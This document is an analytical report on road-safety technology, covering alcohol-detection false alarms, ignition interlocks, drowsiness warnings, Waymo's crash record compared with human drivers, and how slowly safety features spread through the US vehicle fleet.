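- The car checks again before it acts, for example by asking a flagged driver to breathe directly at the sensor. If the second check cleared 90% to 99% of the sober drivers, 2 to 23 million errors would remain.

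The second and third look like ways to build a usable system, while the first only postpones the problem. NHTSA knows of no technology whose maker claims to come close to 99.9%, so present error rates must be considerably worse.

The table shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. It assumes that every vehicle has the system and that it catches every impaired trip.

| False alarms among sober trips | Sober drivers flagged each year | Share of flagged drivers who are drunk | False alarms per vehicle |
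|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 5% | About 9 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 36% | About 1 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 85% | 1 in 11 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 98% | About 1 a century |

### A warning, a speed cap or a refusal to start

Most people would tolerate one false warning light a year. They might also tolerate nine, but at that rate 19 in 20 warnings would be false, and drivers would learn to ignore them.

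A correct warning could help some people who don't realise they are unfit to drive. Nearly 30% of the McLean volunteers who were over the limit said they felt safe to drive. NHTSA is evaluating designs for a dashboard warning light. But a warning cannot stop people who know they are drunk and drive anyway, and alcohol weakens the judgement drivers need to heed it.

A speed cap is more of a nuisance when applied by mistake, but a sober driver limited to 30 mph in town can still get home. The cap would have to depend on the road, because a slow car on a motorway would be a danger among traffic moving at 70 mph.

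Of these responses, only refusing to start the car keeps a drunk driver off the road altogether, but it needs by far the most accurate detector. One false refusal per car per year would leave people stuck outside a hospital or alone in a car park at night. Even so, a simple cost-benefit calculation suggests that refusal could be worthwhile. If alcohol causes 94% of the deaths in drunk-driving crashes, as NHTSA estimates, a system that stopped every drunk driver would have saved about 11,200 lives in 2024, with 227 million false refusals, or about 20,000 for each life saved. If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, the benefits would outweigh the costs as long as a false refusal cost the driver less than about $640 on average, and a taxi home usually costs much less.

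Drivers are unlikely to see it that way, since everyone bears the inconvenience and no one can see their own share of the benefit. They could also have the system disconnected. The Autopian's *New Cars Sold in America Will Be Actively Watching and Judging You* quotes NHTSA acknowledging that federal law does not prohibit owners from removing or disabling safety equipment in their own vehicles. If the system stranded sober people, many of them would disconnect it, and heavy drinkers would have the strongest reason to do so.

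Intervening in a moving car is harder still. NHTSA warns that a car that stops in its lane could be hit from behind or leave an impaired person stranded somewhere unfamiliar. Some new cars can slow down or pull over when a driver stops responding, but a drunk driver is usually awake and steering. The difficulty of intervening in a moving car is a particular problem for cameras, which need to watch someone drive for a while before they can tell whether the person is impaired. The breath sensor is more expensive, but it could give a result before the car moves.

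A car could warn the driver at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 but refuse to start only at 0.15. A sensor that was off by 0.02 would then rarely strand anyone under the legal limit, and the design could still address most alcohol-impaired driving deaths, because about two-thirds involve a driver at 0.15 or above. It would not satisfy the alcohol-measurement part of the 2021 law, which calls for the car to prevent or limit driving at 0.08.

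### Ignition interlocks for convicted drivers

The alcohol interlock shows that a car can be made not to start for a drunk driver. It avoids the accuracy problem of passive sensors by requiring a breath sample, an inconvenience that is easier to justify for convicted drivers than for others.

Interlocks blocked 336,000 starts at 0.08 or above in 2025, according to MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), which relies on data from the main interlock vendors. Most states set the devices at 0.02, and blocked starts at or above that level totaled 2.66 million, so only 13% were at or over the usual legal limit. The count at 0.08 or above has fallen from 404,930 in 2023, but without knowing how many interlocks were in use, it is unclear whether drivers made fewer drunk attempts or fewer cars had the devices. The number of devices seems to matter, since Iowa's interlocks blocked almost as many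 drunk starts as those in Texas, which has nearly ten times as many people.

The 11,904 alcohol-impaired driving deaths of 2024 and the CDC's 127 million episodes of drunk driving work out to about one death per 10,700 drunk trips. If every start that interlocks blocked in 2025 would otherwise have been an average drunk trip, they saved about 32 lives that year. The true number could be higher, because offenders may be more dangerous than the average drunk driver and the count misses people with an interlock who don't drink before driving. It could also be lower, because one person who tries to start the car four times in an evening counts as four blocked starts.

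Studies of state laws find far larger effects. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) compared states from 2001 to 2019. For each state and quarter, it measured the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes against the number of drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was drunk. Changes in traffic, car safety and speed limits also affect the second number, so comparing the two helps remove their influence.

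| Who must have an interlock | Drivers at 0.08 or above in fatal crashes, compared with no law |
|---|---|
| Repeat offenders | 9% fewer |
| Repeat offenders and those with a high alcohol level | 20% fewer |
| All offenders | 26% fewer |

MADD reports the last result as a 26% reduction in drunk-driving deaths, but the study counted drivers rather than deaths and found only an association. A 26% reduction nationwide would mean roughly 3,000 fewer deaths a year, about a hundred times the number implied by the blocked starts. Teoh and colleagues think the laws may deter people who have never been convicted and don't want to end up with an interlock, which could explain part of the difference. But states that pass strict interlock laws may also police drunk driving more, which the study could not measure. Two earlier national studies that Teoh and colleagues cite found reductions of 15% and 7%,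 and MADD's *Studies on the Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks* (2026) lists a 2018 version of the same IIHS research with a figure of 16%. A modest benefit seems well supported, but 26% looks like the top of the range.

*All Offender Ignition Interlocks* (2026), from the American motoring club AAA, estimates that requiring interlocks for all drunk-driving offenders in every state could save 716 lives. That is about 6% of alcohol-impaired driving deaths, a more plausible estimate.

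The results for individual offenders are clearer. An ignition interlock cuts reoffending by more than 60% while it is fitted, according to IIHS's *Mandating ignition interlocks*. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, a 2001 review, reports that once the device is removed, the risk of reoffending returns to that of offenders who never had one. Speed limiters and speed warnings follow the same pattern, and in each case the equipment seems to control the car without changing the driver's habits. This gives supporters of alcohol detection in every new car a good argument for equipment that stays in for the life of the vehicle.

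State laws help to explain why so many offenders never install an interlock. MADD counts 34 states that require one after a first offence, but in 37 states at least some offenders can wait out the period without installing one and then get an ordinary licence back. They are not supposed to drive while they wait, but MADD cites an estimate that 75% of people with suspended licences keep driving.

Changes to the law have helped only a little. IIHS found that Washington State raised its interlock installation rate by 6% when it extended the requirement to first offenders, and by 3% when it moved the decision from the courts to the licensing department. More drivers there also began pleading guilty to lesser charges that didn't require an interlock.

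### Drowsiness and distraction warnings

Warnings are better suited to drowsy drivers than to drunk ones. Most drowsy drivers are sober, few want to fall asleep at the wheel, and they can solve the problem by stopping. But the warning has to come early. A lane departure warning may sound when the driver is already asleep, while a drowsiness warning is supposed to sound when they are only getting tired.

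Older systems detect drowsiness from how long someone has been driving or how they are steering. Newer ones use a camera to look for long blinks, yawns and a nodding head. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from a European project on bias in AI, cites an estimate that fatigue plays a role in 10% to 25% of road accidents in Europe. If the same were true of deaths, fatigue would have been involved in about 1,900 to 4,800 EU road deaths in 2025. A warning in every car that prevented one in ten of these would save 190 to 480 people a year. The one in ten is only an illustration, because there is no good measurement of the share that warnings would prevent.

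Europe should eventually supply crash data on distraction warnings. Larkin (2026) reported in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* that, since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has had to warn drivers who take their eyes off the road. Five months is too short for crash data, and the warnings' effect will be as hard to isolate as that of speed assistance.

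Truck fleets have bought driver-monitoring systems, and they have an advantage over family cars because a manager can order a tired driver to stop. Most of the published claims about these systems come from sellers. *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier* (Raczon, 2026) describes a new Teletrac Navman product that tracks tiny eye movements to warn the driver sooner. Earlier warning is a sensible aim, but a seller's description of what its camera can detect is little evidence that the product prevents crashes.

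Independent evidence on driver monitoring is mixed. NTSB (2026) investigated crashes of Ford vehicles that were using partial automation, a mode in which a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. It listed both alcohol-impaired driving and the limitations of the driver monitoring among the safety issues. So a camera that looks for inattention does not necessarily keep a drunk driver from relying on the automation. Investigations of individual crashes do not show how many others the cameras prevented.

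Warnings could also teach bad habits. NHTSA is concerned that if a car beeps after the driver has looked away for a certain time, drivers may conclude that any shorter glance is fine. ALFIE raises the possibility that a detector works well for some drivers and poorly for others, which an average accuracy figure would hide.

### How many lives alcohol detection could save

The IIHS estimate of nearly 11,000 lives saved a year is close to the total of about 11,200 deaths that NHTSA attributes to alcohol in 2024, so it is an upper limit, like the early estimates for lane and collision warnings.

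Suppose instead that the system catches 80% of drunk drivers and that it is working in 75% of the cars they drive:

11,200 × 80% × 75% = about 6,700 lives a year

That is still a very large benefit, but it requires every vehicle on the road to have the system. When cars with the system do 10% of all driving, the figure is about 670. It would probably be lower in practice, because people who often drive drunk may keep an older car or have the equipment disabled.

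IIHS (2020) expected people to adopt the technology slowly if it were optional. A 2009 survey found public support for the idea, but fewer than half of respondents said they would pay extra for it, even if it cost less than $500. People who drive drunk are presumably not the most willing to pay, so the case for making it standard is stronger than for most safety equipment.

At $150 to $200 for each of 16 million new vehicles, the breath sensor would cost $2.4 to $3.2 billion a year. Once every vehicle had one, the sensors would need to prevent 185 to 246 deaths a year to cover that cost, only about 2% of alcohol-impaired driving deaths. Radar for detecting children in parked cars would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of the deaths it targets to cover its cost. This comparison leaves out the cost of false alarms, which for alcohol detection could easily exceed the cost of the sensors.

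### Privacy and tampering

The objection that gets the most attention is the mistaken claim, spread on social media, that the government will be able to switch off people's cars remotely from 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both explain that it won't. The car itself would do the detecting and the limiting, and no rule requires the equipment yet. Even the Reason Foundation, which opposes the mandate, says that none of the passive systems is being designed to let anyone disable a car from outside.

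The concern about data is better founded. Carmakers have collected and sold driving data without their customers' knowledge, and some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result, according to Consumer Reports. Owners who opt out can lose features such as roadside assistance. A record of how often a car flagged its driver for suspected drinking would be valuable to an insurer or a divorce lawyer, but it would be misleading if two-thirds of the flags were false.

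MADD replies that the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or sell driver data, and that it rejects any technology that gives police or government access. This is only a partial answer, because carmakers have already sold driver data without a law authorising it. Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) adds that driver cameras generally work like sensors, with software that analyses the images without storing them. A software update could change how these systems handle images.

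Justin Brookman, who directs privacy and technology policy at Consumer Reports, supports the technology but wants the sensors to collect only the data they need and keep it in the car rather than send it to the manufacturer or data brokers. A rule could require this with little drawback, since a car can warn a driver or refuse to start without sending data anywhere. Brookman also expects people who don't trust the systems to avoid cars that have them or to try to defeat them.

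## How safe self-driving cars have been

Most of the public evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, because other American operators publish few or no figures on how many miles their cars drive with nobody at the wheel, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets, and researchers outside the company have found much the same. The record is still too short to measure a reduction in deaths precisely, and it includes almost no freeway driving.

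### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million). Waymo calculates that human drivers would have been in 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, which makes its rate 82% lower. That works out to about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. Its rate was also 82% lower for crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% lower for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

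| Kind of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Hitting a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The reduction for pedestrians is 93%, compared with 9% to 27% for automatic braking in ordinary cars. Waymo's cars also had almost no single-vehicle crashes, which lane departure warnings have barely reduced. However, the deadliest single-vehicle crashes happen on fast rural roads, where Waymo does not drive. Rear-end collisions fell least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving does much less to keep a car from being hit than to keep it from hitting others.

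*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, summarises two peer-reviewed papers in which Waymo's researchers used the same general approach. They found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, so the reduction has hardly changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

### How the human benchmark works

To calculate a crash rate for human drivers, Waymo uses police records of crashes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and divides the number of vehicles that crashed by the miles people drove. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where taxis spend much of their time, so Waymo weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

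Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of injury crashes. It does not adjust the rates for crashes in which airbags deployed or someone was seriously injured.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes nearly doubles the human crash rate, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the fair one to compare with a Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles.

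Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file. Waymo counts a crash if anyone involved claims an injury, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. So it would not count a cyclist who falls while swerving around a stopped Waymo, but police records would not normally list a human-driven car in that position either.

The correction for unreported crashes matters a good deal:

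- Human rate with the correction: 3.77 injury crashes per million miles
- Human rate without it: 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56
- Waymo's rate: 0.67, which is 82% below the corrected figure and 74% below the uncorrected one

The 74% is probably too low, because Waymo has to report minor injury claims that a human driver might never take to the police.

### Checks from outside the company

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, avoided the correction. They read descriptions of 736 self-driving car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Because there were so few crashes, the plausible range is 60% to 75%. Injury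 crashes were 81% less frequent.

The researchers sorted the crashes by judgement, which is subjective, but the results look sensible. Police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of those they marked "maybe" and 16% of those they rejected.

The table compares the two sets of figures for injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's run to June 2026 and IIHS's to the end of 2024.

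| Area | Waymo cars, company's count | Human drivers, company's benchmark | Waymo cars, IIHS count | Human drivers, IIHS count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not covered | Not covered |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

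In Phoenix, the IIHS and Waymo crash rates for human drivers are almost identical once the IIHS rate includes unreported crashes (1.33 ÷ 0.68 = 1.96, against Waymo's 1.95). In San Francisco, the same correction raises the IIHS rate from 1.27 to 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is more than three times that. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense districts where its taxis work.

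More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers are in San Francisco, so the choice of benchmark there affects the overall result. If that benchmark were 1.87, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%. This test is unfavorable to Waymo, since central San Francisco is surely more dangerous per mile than its suburbs, but it suggests that the large reduction does not depend on one contestable number.

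Insurance claims are another check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims by other people against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results:

| Compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
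|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| The newest human-driven cars | 86% | 90% |

The comparison with newer cars helps in choosing between driver assistance and self-driving because many newer cars have warnings and automatic braking. The percentages imply that the newest cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. That gap is far smaller than Waymo's, even though it includes the effects of every other difference between new and old cars, including who owns them.

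### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars often travel empty between fares, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody in them. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied cars did, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that set off airbags is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

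The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that a car can beat this average without being "safe", and that comparing it with how well people could drive would be just as legitimate. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way. The average is the right benchmark for estimating how road deaths would change if self-driving cars replaced typical drivers, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi, whose own gain would be smaller than 82%.

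Road conditions do not match either. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A fifth of the human drivers' crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. These differences probably make Waymo look safer. On the other hand, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, so its cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The results are weak evidence of how the cars would do in a snowy town or on a country road.

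Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, complains that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers would agree, since they had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly every description. They think their method will become unworkable as fleets grow, and want operators to report their miles by month and place. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a US trade group, says insurers also need credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of crashes before they can price automated miles differently.

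These objections are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but each one alone lowers the estimated injury reduction from about 80% to somewhere above 70%. It would take a much larger error to eliminate the reduction.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. The US had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles.

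A better benchmark is the IIHS count for non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, where 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The number is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, including those whose drivers were not at fault, which is also the natural way to count Waymo's cars.

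Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least three fatal crashes:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding car slammed into a line of vehicles that had stopped at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died. It was the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, according to NBC Bay Area's Shaban, who reported that nobody blamed the Waymo.
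- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then hit the rider and drove off, and Boing Boing (2025) reported that the police were looking for its driver.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit a man who had stepped into the road, and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. By Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the Waymo had seen him from 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its side. The police said nobody was at fault.

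The Dallas crash came after June 2026, so the 271 million miles include two known fatal crashes, compared with the six expected from human drivers. That is two-thirds fewer, but the estimate is very uncertain. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, they would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The plausible range runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. Counting Dallas, Waymo has had three fatal crashes, and it would need to reach about 400 million miles without another to show any reduction in fatal crashes at the usual standard of evidence.

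The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is not conclusive. It is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected, and two of the three are presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Waymo also sets aside cases for which it could not get a police report in time.

Waymo's record looks somewhat better when fault is considered. No account of the three crashes blames the Waymo. If at least half of the six human drivers expected in fatal crashes had been at fault, the chance of Waymo having no at-fault fatal crashes by luck would be 5% or less. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do, though much of what is known about the Tempe and Dallas crashes comes from Waymo itself.

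Waymo has also tried to answer the question by simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulator, so it had an interest in the result. The simulation also leaves out any mistakes that nobody thought to include.

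### Failures that injury rates miss

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating, and NHTSA opened its own inquiry, which covers about 3,000 of the company's cars. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes another case, in which a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out of it.

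Crash statistics leave out some failures of self-driving cars. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews until a deputy constable got in and drove it away, according to *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026). Delaying an ambulance or fire engine could lead to a death even without a collision.

Waymo's worst recent problems were on freeways. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure in California, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its taxis kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported at the end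 of the month that the company had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix.

Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of their comparisons, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how the cars perform there. Freeway crashes are rarer per mile than city crashes but happen at much higher speed. The closure also shows that a fleet running the same software can repeat one mistake, such as misreading a set of cones, in every car, which human drivers don't do in the same way. A recall can also correct the fault across the whole fleet through a software update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

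### Other operators

Waymo's record does not show how safe other companies' cars are. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis mainly in San Francisco until October 2023. That month a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. The Dallas crash began similarly, but Waymo's car had almost stopped by the time of impact and did not move afterwards. The San Francisco crash and Cruise's handling of regulators after it contributed to the company's closure.

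IIHS found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise may well have crashed more often than Waymo, but the researchers could not calculate its crash rate because they did not have its mileage.

Tesla carries passengers without a human supervisor in several cities in Texas and Florida. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles. Human drivers would have about five injury crashes over that distance, at the rate IIHS found in Waymo's cities. Even if the robotaxis had no injury crashes, that would be weak evidence of how much safer they are and no useful evidence about deaths.

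Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe in 2018, is the only person known to have died after a self-driving car was the first vehicle to hit them. The car had a human safety driver on board, so her death isn't part of the driverless record, but Uber was testing the same kind of technology.

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. None of them seems to publish crash and mileage data that outsiders could compare with local drivers' records, so there is no good way to tell whether their cars are as safe as Waymo's.

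### Partial automation

Results from partial automation (level 2), the only kind of automated steering most people can buy, do not support the case for self-driving. Mueller reported that IIHS found no fewer crashes in cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

The difference probably comes from what the human has to do. A Waymo passenger can fall asleep, but a driver using partial automation has to watch the road while the car does nearly all the work. As the software gets better, the driver has less reason to keep watching, so a system that makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 miles may lull its driver more than one that makes a mistake every day.

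In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. In each, a Ford ran into a stationary vehicle on a highway at night. BlueCruise's driver-monitoring camera did not prevent either crash.

By October 2025, public reports had linked 65 deaths to Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. That count is not enough to judge whether the system is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving, because drivers have used it for billions of miles, many of them on freeways, where deaths per mile are lower.

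## How soon each could save lives

Waymo's cars look much safer than human drivers, but in late 2026 they drove only about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans travelled. Crash warnings are already in tens of millions of cars. But most alerts come only when somebody buys a new car, and Americans are keeping their cars longer than ever.

### How slowly equipment spreads

Americans have about 289 million cars and light trucks. They registered 16 million new ones in 2024 and scrapped 4.5% of the total, or about 13 million, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million sales for 2026. If a feature became standard on every new car tomorrow, it would take 18 years at that rate to sell as many cars with it as there are vehicles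 on the road now. Reaching nearly every vehicle would take longer, because some old cars last for decades.

Americans are replacing their cars more slowly. The average age of vehicles on US roads rose to 12.8 years in 2024 and has since reached 13 for the first time, according to Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), which attributes the rise to expensive new cars and borrowing costs. Axios reports that critics, some of them in Congress, say safety technology is pushing up the price of new cars. If they are right, requiring a long list of safety equipment would slow its spread a little.

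Electronic stability control shows how long a safety feature can take to spread to most vehicles on the road. Sixteen years after its 1995 debut, a quarter of vehicles had it. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurers' research body, expected it to need another four years to reach half of vehicles and 34 years in all to reach 95%. HLDI has since moved the 95% date to the 2030s. Much of the delay came before the feature was standard. New systems tend to start out on a small number of luxury vehicles, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024).

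The Highway Loss Data Institute's (HLDI) 2025 projections, published by the National Safety Council, show lane departure warning in 54% of registered vehicles by 2029 and automatic emergency braking in 55%. According to Automotive Fleet, HLDI expects lane departure warning to reach 95% in 2043 and automatic braking in 2045.

Rear cameras are a better guide to how quickly a legal requirement could spread a new alert. They have been essentially compulsory on new US vehicles since May 2018, and HLDI expects 95% of vehicles to have them by 2039, 21 years later. At the same pace, a speed warning that became compulsory in 2028 would reach 95% of vehicles in about 2049. It may take longer, since many cars already had cameras before 2018.

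A compulsory alert could start saving lives sooner than these dates suggest. Two years of sales come to about 11% of all vehicles, and new cars usually cover more miles a year than old ones, so cars with the alert could account for 10% of miles driven within two years.

### Faster routes

Drivers can get some alerts without buying a new car. A phone can compare its position with a map of speed limits or crash sites, carmakers can send new software to cars that already have the right sensors, and owners can add a device to an old car. An employer can equip all its vehicles at once. How well each method works depends on what the alert has to sense.

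| Route | Speed warning | Hazard-area notice | Child left in the car | Drunk, drowsy or distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Yes | Yes | A reminder at the end of the trip, with no sensing | Poorly, because the phone seldom has a clear view of the driver |
| Software update | If the car reads signs or has a map of limits | If the car has a connected screen | A reminder, but occupant detection only if the sensor is already there | If the car has a camera facing the driver |
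| Added device | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as an alarm in the child seat | Yes, with a camera or breath sensor |
| Employer's fleet | Yes | Yes | Seldom relevant | Yes, and a manager can act on the warning |

The hazard-area notice can spread fastest because Waze already delivers it by phone at almost no cost per driver, but the evidence that it has any effect is the weakest. Occupant detection is the slowest because few older cars have a sensor that could find a sleeping baby. Software updates fall in between. They can reach cars sold over the past several years, but not the 15-year-old cars that would otherwise be the last to get the alert.

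Apps and added devices, by contrast, help only if drivers choose to use them. Drivers who download a speed-warning app probably aren't the ones most likely to kill somebody by speeding, and commuters may not open a navigation app for a route they know by heart. Even equipment that comes with the car often goes unused. A McKinsey study that Smart Cities Dive reported in 2023 found that up to 30% of people whose cars had basic driver-assistance features did not use them.

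Fleets avoid this problem because the employer decides. London's bus limiters took about five years to reach half the fleet, whereas HLDI expected stability control to take 20 years to reach half of American cars. New York City also moved quickly because it did not wait for new vehicles. But such fleets are small compared with the total of 289 million vehicles, and most road deaths happen in crashes that involve no fleet vehicle.

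### The AAA Foundation's forecast

*Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023), written for the AAA Foundation, estimates how many US crashes, injuries and deaths driver assistance would prevent from 2021 to 2050. It is the most detailed forecast of what driver assistance will achieve.

They simulated future crashes using police records from 2017 to 2019 and assumed that Americans would drive 1% more each year. For each simulated crash, they estimated the chance that a vehicle involved would have the relevant system, that the system would be in use, and that it would then avoid the crash. If those chances were 50%, 80% and 50%, for example, the system would prevent 20% of such crashes. The vehicles carried one of four packages. The simplest had only warnings, and the others added adaptive cruise control, then automatic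 braking and steering, and finally partial automation.

The best estimate is that these systems will prevent about 37 million crashes, 14 million injuries and 249,000 deaths over the 30 years, or 16% of the crashes and injuries and 22% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Naumann and colleagues also ran scenarios in which fewer or more people buy and use the systems.

| | Low uptake and use | Best estimate | High uptake and use |
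|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented in 2030 | 3,100 (9%) | 5,800 (16%) | 7,500 (21%) |
| Deaths prevented in 2040 | 6,800 (17%) | 11,000 (28%) | 13,100 (33%) |
| Deaths prevented in 2050 | 9,800 (22%) | 14,700 (34%) | 16,500 (38%) |
| Deaths prevented, 2021–2050 | 152,000 | 249,000 | 298,000 |
| Deaths remaining, 2021–2050 | 994,000 | 896,000 | 848,000 |

(The text of the study gives 16,500 as the best estimate for 2050, but its own results show that this is the figure for high uptake.)

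Most of the benefit comes late. In the best estimate, only 30,000 of the 249,000 lives are saved by the end of 2030, and more than half are saved in the 2040s. Yearly deaths hardly fall, from about 30,000 in 2030 to about 29,000 in 2050, because growing traffic cancels out most of the gain. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation told Smart Cities Dive that the systems "cannot do everything that an alert, attentive, careful, sober driver can do".

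The forecast includes none of the four alerts at issue. It covers forward-collision, lane-departure, blind-spot and pedestrian warnings and the systems built on them, but not speed assistance or technology against drunk driving. It also leaves out road design, new laws, crashes that involve only motorcycles, and self-driving cars, for which Naumann and colleagues had no data on uptake or safety. Its totals therefore can't settle whether alerts or self-driving should come first, but they show how long a good feature takes to deliver its benefits.

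Two of the forecast's assumptions now look wrong, in opposite directions. The forecast probably overstates how well the systems prevent deaths. It assumes that they can prevent many lane departures, which occur in about half of fatal crashes, so it predicts a larger percentage cut in deaths than in crashes. Studies of real crashes have found that automatic braking cuts crashes by a larger percentage than deaths, and that lane systems bring only small or uncertain gains. The model also leaves out vehicle speed, and Naumann and colleagues accept that this probably inflated the result.

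On the other hand, the forecast seems to underestimate how fast automatic braking will spread. It projects the feature in only 65% of vehicles in 2045, while HLDI expects 95%. The two forecasts are close for lane departure and blind-spot warnings.

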